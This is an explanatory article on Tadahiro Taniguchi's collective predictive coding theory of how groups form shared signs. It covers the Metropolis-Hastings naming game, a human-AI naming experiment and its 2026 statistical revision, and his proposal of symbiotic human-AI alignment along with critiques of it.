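# Tadahiro Taniguchi on human–AI coexistence, jointly formed symbols and value alignment

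## How Taniguchi's theory says groups form shared meanings

Tadahiro Taniguchi is a Japanese roboticist who studies how people and machines come to share a language. His Kyoto University staff page, *Taniguchi, Tadahiro*, lists posts at Ritsumeikan University from 2008 to 2024 and a professorship in informatics at Kyoto since then. Researchers in his field, symbol emergence in robotics, build robots that form concepts and words from their own sensory experience, partly to make useful robots and partly to learn how humans do it. He and his co-authors have recently applied the theory behind that work to the relationship between humans and AI. They argue that humans and AI should adapt to each other, and that the values governing AI should develop through that mutual adaptation instead of passing only from people to machines.

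This is a position on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The standard tool of alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use the second model's scores to train the first. All the leading laboratories use this method, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Taniguchi started much earlier, with a question unrelated to alignment. In Ritsumeikan University's *Symbol emergence system science to create real-world AI*, he recalls wondering as a student how we understand the meaning of words when we cannot look into another person's head.

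### Signs that a group makes and then has to follow

Taniguchi studies what he calls a symbol emergence system, a group whose members form a shared set of signs from the bottom up, while those signs in turn constrain how each member thinks and speaks. The members can be people or robots. Taniguchi (2024), in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, describes two simultaneous kinds of contact in such a group. Each member perceives and handles things directly, so even before learning any word for apples, a child can notice that they resemble one another in colour, weight, hardness and the sound they make when they drop. Members also exchange signs. For example, two members look at a stone, one calls it "bababa", and the other accepts the name. If enough exchanges end the same way, the group has a word for stones.

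After that, speakers who ignore the established signs and call stones whatever they like cannot make themselves understood. The established signs also influence how people sort what they see. Complex-systems researchers call this two-way feedback a micro–macro loop.

No member of the group can inspect another's mind. Taniguchi holds that any explanation of how shared meanings form must respect this limit, which rules out the easy solution of pooling everyone's perceptions in one place and working out the best set of words from them.

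### From one brain to many

The 2024 paper ties this picture to predictive coding, a widely accepted theory in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the difference to correct its model of the world. In the statistical version, the prediction error for an observation is its negative log-likelihood, which is larger the less probable the observation is under the model. A second term penalises beliefs that stray far from what the model expected beforehand, so that the brain does not invent a new explanation for every small change in its input. The free energy is the sum of these two terms, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that brains work by reducing it.

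Taniguchi extends his account from one brain to a group using a model built for robots. Researchers in his field had already built robots that sort objects by combining sight, hearing and touch. The software treats the data from each sense as coming from a shared hidden category, and infers which category best accounts for all the data together. In 2019 Yoshinobu Hagiwara and colleagues, including Taniguchi, split a two-sense version of this model and gave each half to a separate agent. The hidden category that had linked two senses inside one robot now linked two robots, and could function as a word. The equations stay the same after the split, but each robot can access only its own half of the model instead of both.

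Collective predictive coding (CPC) extends this idea from the brain to a group. Each member acts as a sense organ, and language serves as the group's internal model. The CPC hypothesis is that human language forms this way, as if the group were one system learning to predict all its members' observations. Taniguchi concludes that the text used to train language models already contains the pooled experience of the people who wrote it, a point that became important in his later writing on AI.

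The mathematics can show that a group could form signs by collective prediction, but whether humans did so is an empirical question. Taniguchi wrote in 2024 that there was not yet sufficient evidence for the hypothesis, though he counted one experiment with human players as partial support. He also acknowledged a gap in the link to Friston's theory, since no one had yet found a language game in which agents reduce free energy by the method that theory uses. The game Taniguchi relies on uses random sampling instead, so he called the idea of a whole society minimising free energy a "speculation".

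Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, give the quantity in question, the collective free energy, as a sum of three terms for each object:

F = R + I + C

R is prediction error, which adds up how badly each agent's private perception accounts for that agent's sensory input. I is individual regularization, which measures how far each agent's private perception is from what the shared sign leads that agent to expect. If the group's sign for an object is "cup", but an agent perceives something unlike anything it would call a cup, this term is large. C is collective regularization, which measures the distance between the group's belief about which sign fits the object and the prior, meaning how probable each sign was before any agent observed the object.

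No member of the group can calculate this sum, because it depends on everyone's private states. A smaller term is not always better. C is lowest when the group has no idea which sign applies and falls back on the prior. In an image-naming simulation in the same paper, agents that weighed each other's proposals ended with a higher C than agents that accepted everything (2.27 against 1.95), but a lower I (21.5 against 22.8) and a lower sum.

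### The naming game

In Taniguchi's theory, agents must combine their evidence while exchanging only signs. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) defines a procedure for doing this, called the Metropolis–Hastings naming game. It is named after the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to compute directly. The algorithm proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one.

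In the Metropolis–Hastings naming game (MHNG), two agents look at the same object from different positions and each forms a private perception of it. The speaker then picks a sign at random, with probabilities set by how well each sign fits the speaker's own perception. The listener compares that proposal with the sign it currently holds for the object and accepts with probability

min(1, P(listener's perception | proposed sign) / P(listener's perception | current sign)).

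The listener therefore always accepts a proposed sign that fits its perception at least as well as its current sign. It accepts a worse one only some of the time, and less often the worse it fits. When the pair has covered all the objects, the listener updates its categories to suit the signs it now holds, and the two swap roles.

In most earlier simulations of language formation, the agents received feedback on whether each exchange had succeeded. The psychologist Michael Tomasello objected that children seldom learn words this way. The MHNG drops the feedback and instead assumes joint attention, meaning that both agents know they are looking at the same thing.

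To see how the evidence is combined, suppose there are two signs, equally probable at first, and that both agents' perceptions stay fixed.

| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the speaker's evidence | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the listener's evidence | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product of the two | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Joint posterior | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The joint posterior in the last row is the probability of each sign given both agents' observations. An observer who knew both agents' rows could compute it by multiplying the two likelihoods for each sign and rescaling the results to add up to one. The agents cannot do this, because neither knows the other's row.

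They play the game instead. The speaker's evidence favours sign 1 by two to one, so it proposes sign 1 two thirds of the time and sign 2 one third of the time. If the listener holds sign 1 and hears sign 2, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and it always switches. If it holds sign 2 and hears sign 1, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, and it switches with probability 0.25. So in any round, a listener on sign 1 moves to sign 2 with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and a listener on sign 2 moves to sign 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. These moves balance when the listener holds sign 1 with probability 1/3 and sign 2 with probability 2/3. This is the joint posterior, which they reach without sharing any observations.

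The process also converges quickly. If a listener starts with sign 1, the probability that it holds sign 1 is 2/3 after one round, 1/2 after two and 5/12 after three. Each round halves the gap between this probability and its limit of 1/3.

The speaker's evidence affects how often it proposes each sign, the listener's evidence affects how readily it accepts, and these effects multiply. The listener would hold sign 1 two thirds of the time if it accepted every proposal, reflecting only the speaker's evidence, and one fifth of the time if it used only its own evidence.

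In the 2026 joint-attention paper, Taniguchi and colleagues tested how much it matters that the listener can reject proposals. They ran 16 simulations of a world of 256 objects of four kinds, which two agents saw through different noisy projections. They compared the agents' groupings with the true kinds using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is what chance would produce. Agents playing the MHNG averaged 0.92, about the same as a central program that could read both agents' perceptions (0.91). Agents that accepted every proposal scored 0.47, lower than the 0.65 scored by agents that never communicated.

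A second simulation used camera images of ten scanned fruits and vegetables. Agents that accepted everything used the same sign for the same object far more often than agents that never communicated (61% of the time against 11%), but they were no better at telling the objects apart. They scored 0.54, against 0.55 without communication and 0.83 with the MHNG.

These simulations are not enough to judge one-way alignment. Neither agent was designed to be better informed than the other, so the results do not show how a learner should treat a teacher who knows more. Taniguchi and colleagues also point out in the 2022 paper that the theorem still holds when one agent only speaks and the other only listens. The listener must weigh proposals against its own evidence, but the two agents do not have to adapt to each other. The case for mutual adaptation therefore needs other support.

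The guarantee is also narrower than the phrase "shared meaning" suggests. In the example, the listener keeps switching signs rather than settling on sign 2, and only the long-run proportions are stable. The speaker keeps its own sign, which may differ from the listener's. The calculation also held both perceptions fixed, whereas the agents in the full game revise their categories as they play. Taniguchi and colleagues state that they have no general proof of convergence for that case, so the evidence that it works comes from the simulations.

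### What the theory takes for granted

The early CPC papers built a shared sign into the model and showed how agents could infer it. The 2026 paper examines what must be true of the world for such a sign to be available, and in doing so states the theory's assumptions more clearly than the earlier work did.

The first is a common object. Two people look at one apple from opposite sides and receive different images. Since a single apple caused both, their perceptions are not statistically independent: if mine is of the sort that apples produce, yours probably is too. The paper averages over all the objects the world might have supplied and arrives at a measure of this dependence,

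V = log [ P(both perceptions | one object) / P(both perceptions | two unrelated objects) ].

V is positive when the two perceptions fit together better as views of one thing than as views of two. It enters the group's free energy as a coupling between the agents, without an added reward for agreement. The derivation requires that each agent's model already predict that agent's observations with the right frequencies. It also depends entirely on both agents perceiving the same object. This is not a problem for apples, but anyone who wants to extend the argument to words like "fair" would need to explain what both parties are observing.

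The second assumption is that the world divides into a finite number of categories. The joint distribution of the two agents' perceptions then splits exactly into one component per category, and each component's number can serve as a word. Taniguchi and colleagues offer this assumption as a model of a coarse description that people can share, not as a claim that nature comes in such kinds. They also concede that private observations do not determine a single correct way to divide the world into categories.

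Getting from there to CPC takes an approximation, because the CPC model treats the two perceptions as unrelated once the category is known. If this apple is unusually large, both viewers will tend to see that, but the word "apple" leaves out whatever their perceptions share beyond the category. The paper's formula for this loss is the mutual information that remains between the two perceptions once the category is fixed.

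Even then the label is, in the paper's words, "a candidate for a referential symbol, not by itself a social symbol". Each agent still has to learn to attach the same sign to its own matching category. Agreement on signs does not prove that this has gone well, since two agents can use the same words consistently and both categorize things badly.

The model leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by joint attention. Its agents are not aware of each other's awareness, share no goals and do not intend to communicate. They do not act on the world or get anything back from it. The exact results also apply mainly to pairs. They extend to a larger group if every member is looking at the same object at once. For a population whose members meet two at a time, which is closer to how people use language, Taniguchi and colleagues leave open whether the many pairwise couplings reduce to a single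 shared sign.

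## How AI enters the theory in his talks and writing, 2021 to early 2026

Taniguchi came to AI alignment through his work on household robots. In April 2021 he began a five-year project on co-creative learning, in which a person and a machine work out shared signs together. *Foundation of Co-creative Learning based on Symbol Emergence Systems Theory*, the project's entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants, describes a problem with earlier work on robots that learn words. That work treated the human teacher's language as fixed, although languages change as people use them. Taniguchi planned to let people and robots create the signs they needed for a job and to test the idea on a home-cleaning robot, but his opening outline does not mention AI alignment.

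He made a similar point in *Toward Robots We Can Live Together*, a Ritsumeikan University interview from May 2023. He said that machine learning treats human language as a teacher who is always right, but people do not learn that way. Parents guess what a child means by its first words, and researchers from different fields struggle to agree on terms. He also said that AI could exist as an individual, like the robot friends of Japanese animation, though he admitted that few researchers were trying to build one.

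By June 2024 he was talking about language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *深層学習と記号システムのその先へ* ("Beyond deep learning and symbol systems"), Taniguchi (2024) told a science ministry committee on research priorities that AI's use of language inevitably influences people. Since the models learn from human text, people and models form a feedback loop. He asked for work on "symbiotic AI alignment", which would study people and AI as one coupled system, alongside the existing debate about making AI obey. The phrase still had a question mark after it in his list of research topics.

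The idea then appeared in his grant project's report for fiscal 2024, which KAKEN reproduces. He and his team wrote that an experiment with humans and machines had supported their hypothesis, and that they had come to see the approach as a possible contribution to symbiotic alignment. So alignment was a new use for the theory, which had dealt little with values.

In September 2024 Taniguchi published an edited book on symbol emergence systems, with a subtitle that translates as "toward an understanding of 'meaning' in the coming society of AI symbiosis". The subtitle appears in *集合的予測符号化仮説* (2024), a flyer from CHAIN, a Hokkaido University research centre, for his seminar on 26 September. The seminar's title referred to a theory connecting individual cognition with the culture of a society. More than twenty researchers contributed to the book's English edition, *Symbol Emergence Systems*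 (2026). The bookseller BookCurl lists chapters on ethics, the legal system and life with generative AI, as well as on robots and child development.

### The argument that AI joins in

His talks and papers from these years contain an argument with four steps:

1. A group's language encodes what its members have learned about the world.
2. Language models learn from that record.
3. What the models produce flows back into human speech and decisions.
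4. So language models now take part in forming the meanings that people share.

Only the first step is purely about human society. Its strong form is the CPC hypothesis, for which Taniguchi himself thought the evidence insufficient in 2024. The argument needs only the weaker claim that texts preserve much of what people have found out, which hardly anyone would dispute. But a model that learns from texts also learns the mistakes, fiction and propaganda in them, and it learns disproportionately from the people who write most.

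### Language models as collective world models

Language models learn from human text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of writing. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about what models gain from this training.

They start from two meanings of "world model". A Type 1 model belongs to a single agent, which learns it by sensing and acting and uses it to predict what will happen next. A Type 2 model is structured knowledge about the world that need not depend on any one agent's experience, such as which cities are capitals. Language models are a puzzle under both meanings, because a system with no body has no way to learn a Type 1 model, and it is hard to see how it could learn a Type 2 model without any access to the world.

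Taniguchi and colleagues answer that it learns at second hand. People build Type 1 models through their own experience and pool them in language, and the language then works as a "collective world model" of which a language model learns a statistical approximation. They write the process as a chain:

people's internal states → text → the language model's internal state

In the first stage, society encodes experience as text. The paper treats each sentence as a random sample from the group's shared belief about what to say, given everything its members have perceived and done. In the second stage, the language model builds its own internal state from the text. According to Taniguchi and colleagues, it recovers the relations among concepts, but not anyone's actual experiences.

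Their example comes from word2vec, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "UK" from those for "London" and adding those for "France" gives a result close to "Paris". They say this works because the people who wrote the text it learned from already knew the relation between countries and capitals. They also use the theory to explain why models trained on text and on images tend to develop similar internal structures, since both kinds of data ultimately come from the same world.

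The paper goes too far when it says that the structure inside the model "necessarily mirrors" the structure in human minds. To predict text well, a model has to capture the regularities in text, but whether it must organise them as people do is an empirical question. Taniguchi and colleagues concede that direct evidence for their hypothesis is still limited, and they cite work in which language models were unreliable simulators of the world. The chain also implies that if text is the only link between people and the model, anything people never put into words cannot reach it. A model that also trains on images or video has a second source of information, which the chain leaves out.

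The hypothesis is about where a model's knowledge comes from. It assumes that a text-trained model has no sensory experience, and it does not imply that the model perceives anything, has a point of view or has experienced the world. Taniguchi kept to this position in January 2026, in a plenary talk to robotics engineers at the SII symposium in Cancún. In *Collective Predictive Coding and World Models in LLMs*, Taniguchi (2026) said that language models may appear to comprehend the world "as if they possessed embodied experience". He closed by restating the theory and applying it to robot design, arguing that engineers should connect what a robot gets from language with what it learns through its own body.

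### What comes back to people

Taniguchi's evidence that AI output changes human language is thin. He showed the ministry committee a Google Trends chart for the phrase "delve into", which GPT-4 uses heavily, and said the phrase had been growing more popular since March 2023. He described this as a personal check.

Google Trends, though, measures how often people search for a phrase, not how often they use it. Some people may have looked up "delve into" because they kept seeing it in chatbot text, and others because they had heard it was a sign of such text. He also charted only one phrase, so the figures do not show whether similar phrases that chatbots seldom use rose as well. A better test would take speech or writing that people produced without AI help and compare how their use of words that models favour, and of words they do not, changed after the models came out.

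Even a good result on that test would support only part of the claim, because people can start using a phrase more often without changing what they mean by it, let alone what they decide. "Delve into", for example, meant the same thing in 2024 as in 2022. Evidence for the claim about meanings would be people sorting cases differently after interacting with a model, such as calling something "bullying" that they would previously have called "teasing".

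Even if the influence is real, being a participant in Taniguchi's sense takes more than influence. In the naming game, each agent has its own observations and weighs what it hears against them. By his account, a language model trained only on text has no observations of the world, because all its evidence came from people.

In the earlier example with two signs, the two agents' combined evidence favoured sign 2 by two to one. A language model that learned everything it knows from those two agents would also favour sign 2 by two to one. If the group counts the model as a third independent observer, it multiplies the ratios and gets four to one. The probability of sign 2 then rises from 2/3 to 4/5, although nobody has observed anything new, because the group has counted the same evidence twice.

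Taniguchi's slides mention a related problem, "AI cannibalism", in which models train on text that other models wrote. One of the research topics he proposed to the ministry was developing robots that sense the real world and feed what they find back into the language. This would help with both problems because the robots would be a source of new evidence.

Chatbots also differ from the naming game's listener in how they learn. A chatbot can pick up a user's new word within a conversation, but its stored parameters normally stay the same. The word has a lasting effect on the model only if it appears in the text developers use to train a later version. The loop between people and models therefore runs through the companies that choose the training data, and the naming game has no counterpart to them.

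### From words to science, norms and institutions

If the theory covered only names for objects, it would have little bearing on how people and AI should live together. Taniguchi widened it first to science. Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science*, match the parts of the theory to the work of a research community:

| In the theory | In language | In science |
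|---|---|---|
| Observations | What each person senses | Each scientist's data |
| Private representations | Concepts and mental images | Hypotheses and hunches |
| Shared signs | Words and sentences | Papers and accepted theories |
| The exchange | A language game | Writing papers and peer review |

An author who submits a paper is like the speaker who proposes a sign, and the reviewer is like the listener. If reviewers accept papers according to how well they fit what the reviewers know, the accepted papers will reflect the knowledge of both sides, as the signs in the naming game do. But Taniguchi and colleagues notice that a reviewer whose data differ greatly from the author's may reject sound papers unfairly often. They therefore offer a second reading, in which both work from the same public data and the reviewer contributes only background knowledge.

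The comparison with peer review partly holds, because scientists study the same phenomena and prediction is a central test of their theories. But reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and important, which the listener in the naming game does not do. The guarantee about combining evidence depends on the exact rule the listener uses to accept or reject a name, so a rough likeness doesn't show that it holds for peer review.

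In June 2025 he added AI to this picture at a seminar on machine learning and physics. Taniguchi (2025), in *科学のモデルとしての集合的予測符号化* ("Collective predictive coding as a model of science"), described "AI scientists", programs that carry out research from hypothesis to finished paper, as new members of the scientific community with abilities of their own. He said that replacing researchers with such programs would not amount to replacing science, because science is done by a whole community. He answered "maybe" to whether careless use of generative AI could destroy existing scientific communities, pointing to mass submissions of AI-written papers and the collapse of reviewing. He also answered "maybe" to whether AI would lead science in a good direction, adding that nobody knows.

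His "no" rests partly on defining science as the activity of a community, which no single program can replace, however capable it becomes. But he also said that AI was only replacing parts of the system piece by piece. That judgement describes the situation in June 2025 and would need revising if AI agents came to do most of the experiments, writing and reviewing.

Extending the theory to norms and institutions is a bigger step. In March 2025, at the CPC Spring Camp, a research retreat on the theory, Taniguchi presented *Collective Predictive Coding as a Unified Theory for the Socio-Cognitive Human Minds* (2025). He listed law, norms, logic and scientific findings among the shared signs that the theory should explain, and again showed the ministry slide on symbiotic alignment.

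The fullest version is in Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues (2025), *System 0/1/2/3*. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. Taniguchi and his co-authors add a level at each end. System 0 is the physics of the body, which, for example, lets a well-built pair of mechanical legs walk down a slope without a motor or computer. System 3 is the very slow process by which a society forms its language, norms and institutions. Brains adapt by changing their neural connections, and the authors hold that societies also adapt by changing their signs. They write that, if the CPC hypothesis is correct, the group as a whole reduces free energy at this level.

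This account of System 3 is mainly about human society, but the paper also discusses AI at length. For example, it compares the step-by-step reasoning of language models to System 2 and reviews experiments in which several language models work together. The authors suggest that robots with unfamiliar bodies might develop languages unlike ours, and in their conclusion they name AI alignment as one field where the theory could be useful. They call for empirical validation of the whole framework.

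The paper's account of norms draws on the French philosopher Henri Bergson. When people act together, some ways of behaving become established as rules and morality because they solve coordination problems. Norms fit the theory less well than science does. A new country cannot learn from observation whether its drivers should keep left or right, and once everyone follows either rule, traffic is equally easy to predict. The paper's formula for collective free energy does include each member's actions and rewards, so it takes some account of what people want. But prediction alone cannot separate a good norm from a bad one that everyone obeys, since a strict caste system can also make behaviour very predictable.

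## The human–AI naming experiment of 2025 and its 2026 revision

In June 2025 Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues posted *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, which reported an experiment where people played the naming game with a computer. They presented it as evidence for a new kind of machine learning and as a step towards mutual alignment. Their October 2026 revision kept the data but dropped the claim that the MHNG rule had done better than accepting whatever the human said.

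### Three targets for a learner

Okumura and colleagues define co-creative learning by what the learner is trying to find out. Suppose a human and an AI each observe part of an object and need a sign for it. The target then depends on the kind of learning:

- supervised learning: P(sign | the human's observations)
- unsupervised learning: P(sign | the AI's observations)
- co-creative learning: P(sign | both sets of observations)

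In supervised learning, the human labels objects and the AI learns to reproduce those labels, so the human's perception limits what the AI can learn. In unsupervised learning, the AI sorts objects using only its own data. The goal of co-creative learning is the joint posterior, and neither party is the authority.

"Creative" here means only that the pair ends up with signs that neither had beforehand and neither could have worked out alone, because each lacked part of the information. Okumura and colleagues do not claim that the pair invents more abstract or complex ideas.

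Their formal definition also requires that the expected collective free energy never rise from one step to the next. In this paper, this energy is a constant plus the distance between the pair's belief and the joint posterior. They call the condition equivalent to converging on the joint posterior, but it is weaker, since two agents who never change their beliefs also satisfy it.

### The earlier experiment with pairs of people

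The group had first tested the game on humans alone, in an experiment that Taniguchi counted in 2024 as partial support for the CPC hypothesis. In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) paired 20 people and put the partners in separate rooms. Each person sorted 15 coloured circles into categories labelled A to E. The partners then took turns proposing a label for a circle and accepting or rejecting the other's proposal.

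From the way each person sorted the circles, the researchers estimated the probability r with which the MHNG rule would accept each proposal. They then fitted a straight line to the actual decisions:

P(person accepts) = a × r + b

Someone who followed the rule exactly would have a = 1 and b = 0, and someone who ignored it would have a = 0. Across all players, a was 0.51 and b was 0.48. People therefore accepted nearly half of the proposals they would almost never have accepted under the rule, and nearly all of those they would always have accepted. The researchers suggest that respect for a partner can make people more willing to accept that partner's proposals. Even so, the rule predicted the decisions better than four alternatives, including a fixed acceptance rate.

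Both partners saw the same circles, so neither had information that the other lacked. The experiment could show how people respond to proposed names, but not whether a pair can combine different evidence.

### Sorting circles with a computer

The human–AI experiment gave the two players different information. Each image was a notched circle defined by five numbers: lightness, two colour values, notch angle and size. People saw a grey version showing lightness, angle and size. The computer received the lightness and the two colour values as numbers. The images came from three categories that overlapped heavily in what either player could observe.

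Okumura and colleagues recruited 90 people through CrowdWorks, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. They dropped 21 whose logs showed inactivity or a failure to follow instructions, such as never changing a classification. Excluding them could have skewed the comparison, because a partner's behaviour may affect whether people keep revising their answers.

The remaining 69 each sorted ten images into categories A, B and C, then played 20 rounds in which each image came up once, making 200 naming turns. The computer's response to the human's proposals depended on the group:

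- It followed the MHNG rule with 26 people.
- It always accepted with 20 people.
- It always rejected with 23 people.

Okumura and colleagues use the always-accepting computer to represent supervised learning, in which the human teaches and the machine copies, and the always-rejecting computer to represent unsupervised learning. In every group, the computer proposed names based on its own state, and the person could accept or reject them.

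### What the players learned

The researchers measured accuracy with the adjusted Rand index, as in the earlier simulations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

They also measured agreement with the joint posterior. A program used both players' observations to calculate how probable each sign was for each image, and the researchers compared these probabilities with how often the player used each sign in the last five rounds. A score of 1 means the two match exactly. Scores near 0 are unlikely in practice, because a player who used all three signs equally often would still score one third against a program that gave one sign per image a probability of 1.

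| | MHNG rule | Always accepts | Always rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's sign accuracy, start | 0.055 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Computer's sign accuracy, end | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.404 |
| Computer's agreement with joint posterior | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.468 |
| Human's category accuracy, start | 0.438 | 0.394 | 0.344 |
| Human's category accuracy, end | 0.490 | 0.473 | 0.319 |
| Human's agreement with joint posterior | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.650 |

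The computer that followed the MHNG rule reached clearly higher agreement than the one that always rejected the human's names. If the groups did not differ, a gap at least that large would have a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. But the computer that always accepted also did clearly better than the one that always rejected, and the test found no significant difference between always accepting and following the MHNG rule (p = 0.227). The experiment therefore shows that accepting the human's names improved agreement, but it doesn't show that accepting them selectively had any further benefit.

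Agreement is also a measure that favors the theory, because the target comes from the same statistical model that the computer uses, and the MHNG is designed to sample from that target. A high score shows that the method still works when one player is human, which the mathematics could not guarantee.

Accuracy is a more independent test because it uses the true categories, but the evidence on it is weaker. The MHNG computer's advantage over the always-rejecting one was significant when the researchers corrected for the three comparisons on that measure (p = 0.017), but not when they corrected for all fifteen comparisons in the study (p = 0.075). They call the advantage suggestive. Most of the improvement also happened without the human's help, since the score of the computer that rejected every name still rose from −0.057 to 0.404.

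The computer's private categories, as distinct from its signs, ended up about equally accurate in all three groups. Okumura and colleagues see this as what CPC predicts, because the combined knowledge is held in the shared signs and not in either player's own model.

Differences among the human players were weak. Those paired with the always-rejecting computer ended with the lowest scores, but no two groups differed significantly. Okumura and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to people following the rule only approximately. They also warn that a partner that rejects everything may frustrate people, so the lower scores need not come from a lack of information.

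### How closely people followed the rule

The researchers again fitted a straight line, as in 2023, and found a slope of 0.645 and a baseline of 0.201. People accepted about 20% of names whose acceptance probability under the rule was close to 0, and about 85% of those whose probability was 1. They were therefore more selective with a computer than the earlier players had been with each other, but the tasks differed too much to attribute this to the partner. The slope also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.300.

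This is good evidence that people did not accept names at random, but weaker evidence that they used this particular rule. Any sensible player accepts names that fit and rejects names that don't, which would also produce a positive slope. And if the computer proposes the name a person already uses, the two likelihoods in the rule are identical and r is automatically 1, so accepting the name counts as support for the rule even though it changes nothing. A stricter test would use only the turns on which the two players held different names.

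### Why the always-accept result matters

The case for mutual adaptation depends on showing that it has some advantage over one-way teaching, as well as that humans and AI can build shared signs together. In this experiment, the always-accepting computer represented one-way teaching, and the study did not find that mutual adaptation had an advantage over it.

Okumura and colleagues point out that it also did not show that the two methods are equally good. The MHNG computer had the higher average on both measures, and the groups were small. With this sample size and variation, an ordinary t-test would detect a true accuracy gap of 0.14 only about half the time.

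The always-accepting computer did far better than earlier simulations of agents that accepted everything might suggest. In those simulations neither agent filtered the other's proposals, but here the human still did. A person who weighed the computer's proposals and changed some labels would pass on labels that already reflected both players' evidence, and the computer could copy them. The humans' agreement with the joint posterior was almost the same with an always-accepting partner (0.722) as with an MHNG partner (0.728), which fits this explanation.

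If that is right, the always-accept condition was not purely one-way. It resembles an arrangement in which an AI offers information, a person decides what to believe, and the AI defers to that decision. This keeps the human in charge while using the AI's information, so it is an important alternative to mutual adaptation. To compare this arrangement with strict one-way teaching, a future experiment would need a group in which the computer never proposes names.

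Okumura and colleagues reply, fairly, that their contribution lies in a mechanism that responds to evidence, "not in demonstrating superior performance over unconditional acceptance". Such a mechanism should matter most when the human is often wrong, because a computer that accepts everything also accepts the human's mistakes. The experiment did not vary how reliable the human was. The authors suggest partly reliable partners and noisy acceptance as future comparisons.

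The 2026 revision says that the experiment, in which players sorted circles, does not "establish alignment of values or goals". The task had a correct answer, which the researchers knew and the players were trying to find. People who disagree about values may have no such answer to find, even if they pool everything they have observed.

### From the first version to the revision

The two versions of the paper analyse the same 69 people and report almost identical averages but draw different conclusions. In June 2025, Okumura and colleagues compared the groups with t-tests and reported that the MHNG computer beat the always-accepting one on accuracy (p = 0.046) and agreement (p = 0.033). They did not correct for multiple comparisons, saying they had specified these comparisons in advance. They concluded that the MHNG rule was more effective than always accepting or always rejecting.

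The revision uses rank-based tests and applies Holm's correction, which makes significance harder to reach when a study compares several groups. The two p-values became 0.173 and 0.227. The authors now state that they had not preregistered the outcomes or designated any comparison as confirmatory. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier justification.

Neither result would have been significant on the new tests even without Holm's correction. The method multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. The 0.227 was the largest of its three, so it stayed the same, and the 0.173 was about 0.087 before doubling. The original finding was so close to the significance threshold that it depended on which reasonable test the researchers chose.

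The revision also weakened the claims about alignment. The first version said that co-creative learning "realizes a form of bidirectional, symbiotic AI alignment", while the revision says that it "is hypothesized to provide a basis for" such alignment. The 2025 discussion also suggested that alignment could arise through building shared models instead of imposing predefined human values, and that this might be more robust than top-down methods. The 2026 discussion calls the connection a theoretical hypothesis and refers readers to the group's separate proposal for symbiotic alignment. The revised paper still says that the approach might lead to "more robust and ethically sound AI systems in the long term".

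### Captions and emotions

Related studies have tried the same acceptance rule on richer material, but only between artificial agents. In *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game*, Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues (2025) had two image-captioning models propose captions to each other. One had been trained on photographs with hand-written descriptions. Its score on that kind of image, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 31.6 to 20.8 under the rule and to 9.6 when it accepted every caption. The rule therefore preserved more of what the model had learned in training, although accepting every caption taught both models to imitate the captions in each other's training data more closely. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents that formed emotion categories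 from actors' faces and voices and from artificial bodily signals. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.51 with the rule, 0.22 when they accepted everything and 0.01 without communication. But the researchers generated the bodily signals from the emotion labels, so the input already contained much of the structure the agents were supposed to find. A simulation that Taniguchi did not co-author comes closer to values because its agents have preferences. In *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model*, Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026) started with one agent that preferred a high body temperature and one that preferred a low one, and both ended up preferring something in between. The compromise follows largely from the model's design, because when an agent's proposed symbol is rejected, an update rule shifts its preferences towards the outcome it expects from the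 other agent's symbol. The simulation shows that such a rule can produce agreement, but not that people or AI systems would follow it, or that the party who gives way ought to.

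## The 2026 proposal of symbiotic alignment and the objections to it

In March 2026 Taniguchi and his co-authors posted *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding*, a paper that uses the theory to take a position on AI alignment. By symbiotic alignment they mean that humans and AI adapt to each other. They contrast it with unilateral alignment, in which human values pass one way to the AI and constrain it, and their abstract gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as the example.

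### The complaint about one-way control

Their complaint starts from political and social polarization. According to the abstract, algorithms "optimizing for individual engagement" have made polarization worse, and one-way control is "ill-suited" to problems that arise in a whole population. If a video site shows each viewer whatever that viewer will watch longest, every recommendation may suit the person who gets it, but the viewers may still split into hostile camps. Testing the system against one user's wishes at a time would miss that split.

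This is a good argument against judging AI one user at a time, but a weaker one against letting people set the target. The site's owners could tell the algorithm to favour videos that people in both camps find worthwhile, which would still be one-way control, with a goal defined for the group. Polarization is a reason for mutual adaptation only if nobody can write down a good enough collective goal in advance. That may be true, but the harm done by engagement algorithms does not prove it.

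### What the agents would optimize

The proposal treats humans and AI as learners in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents act in a shared world and each learns from its own rewards. It adds a collective regularization term, which pushes the agents to reduce their collective free energy "while preserving individual autonomy". Each agent still pursues its own reward, but the term also draws it towards beliefs the group can share.

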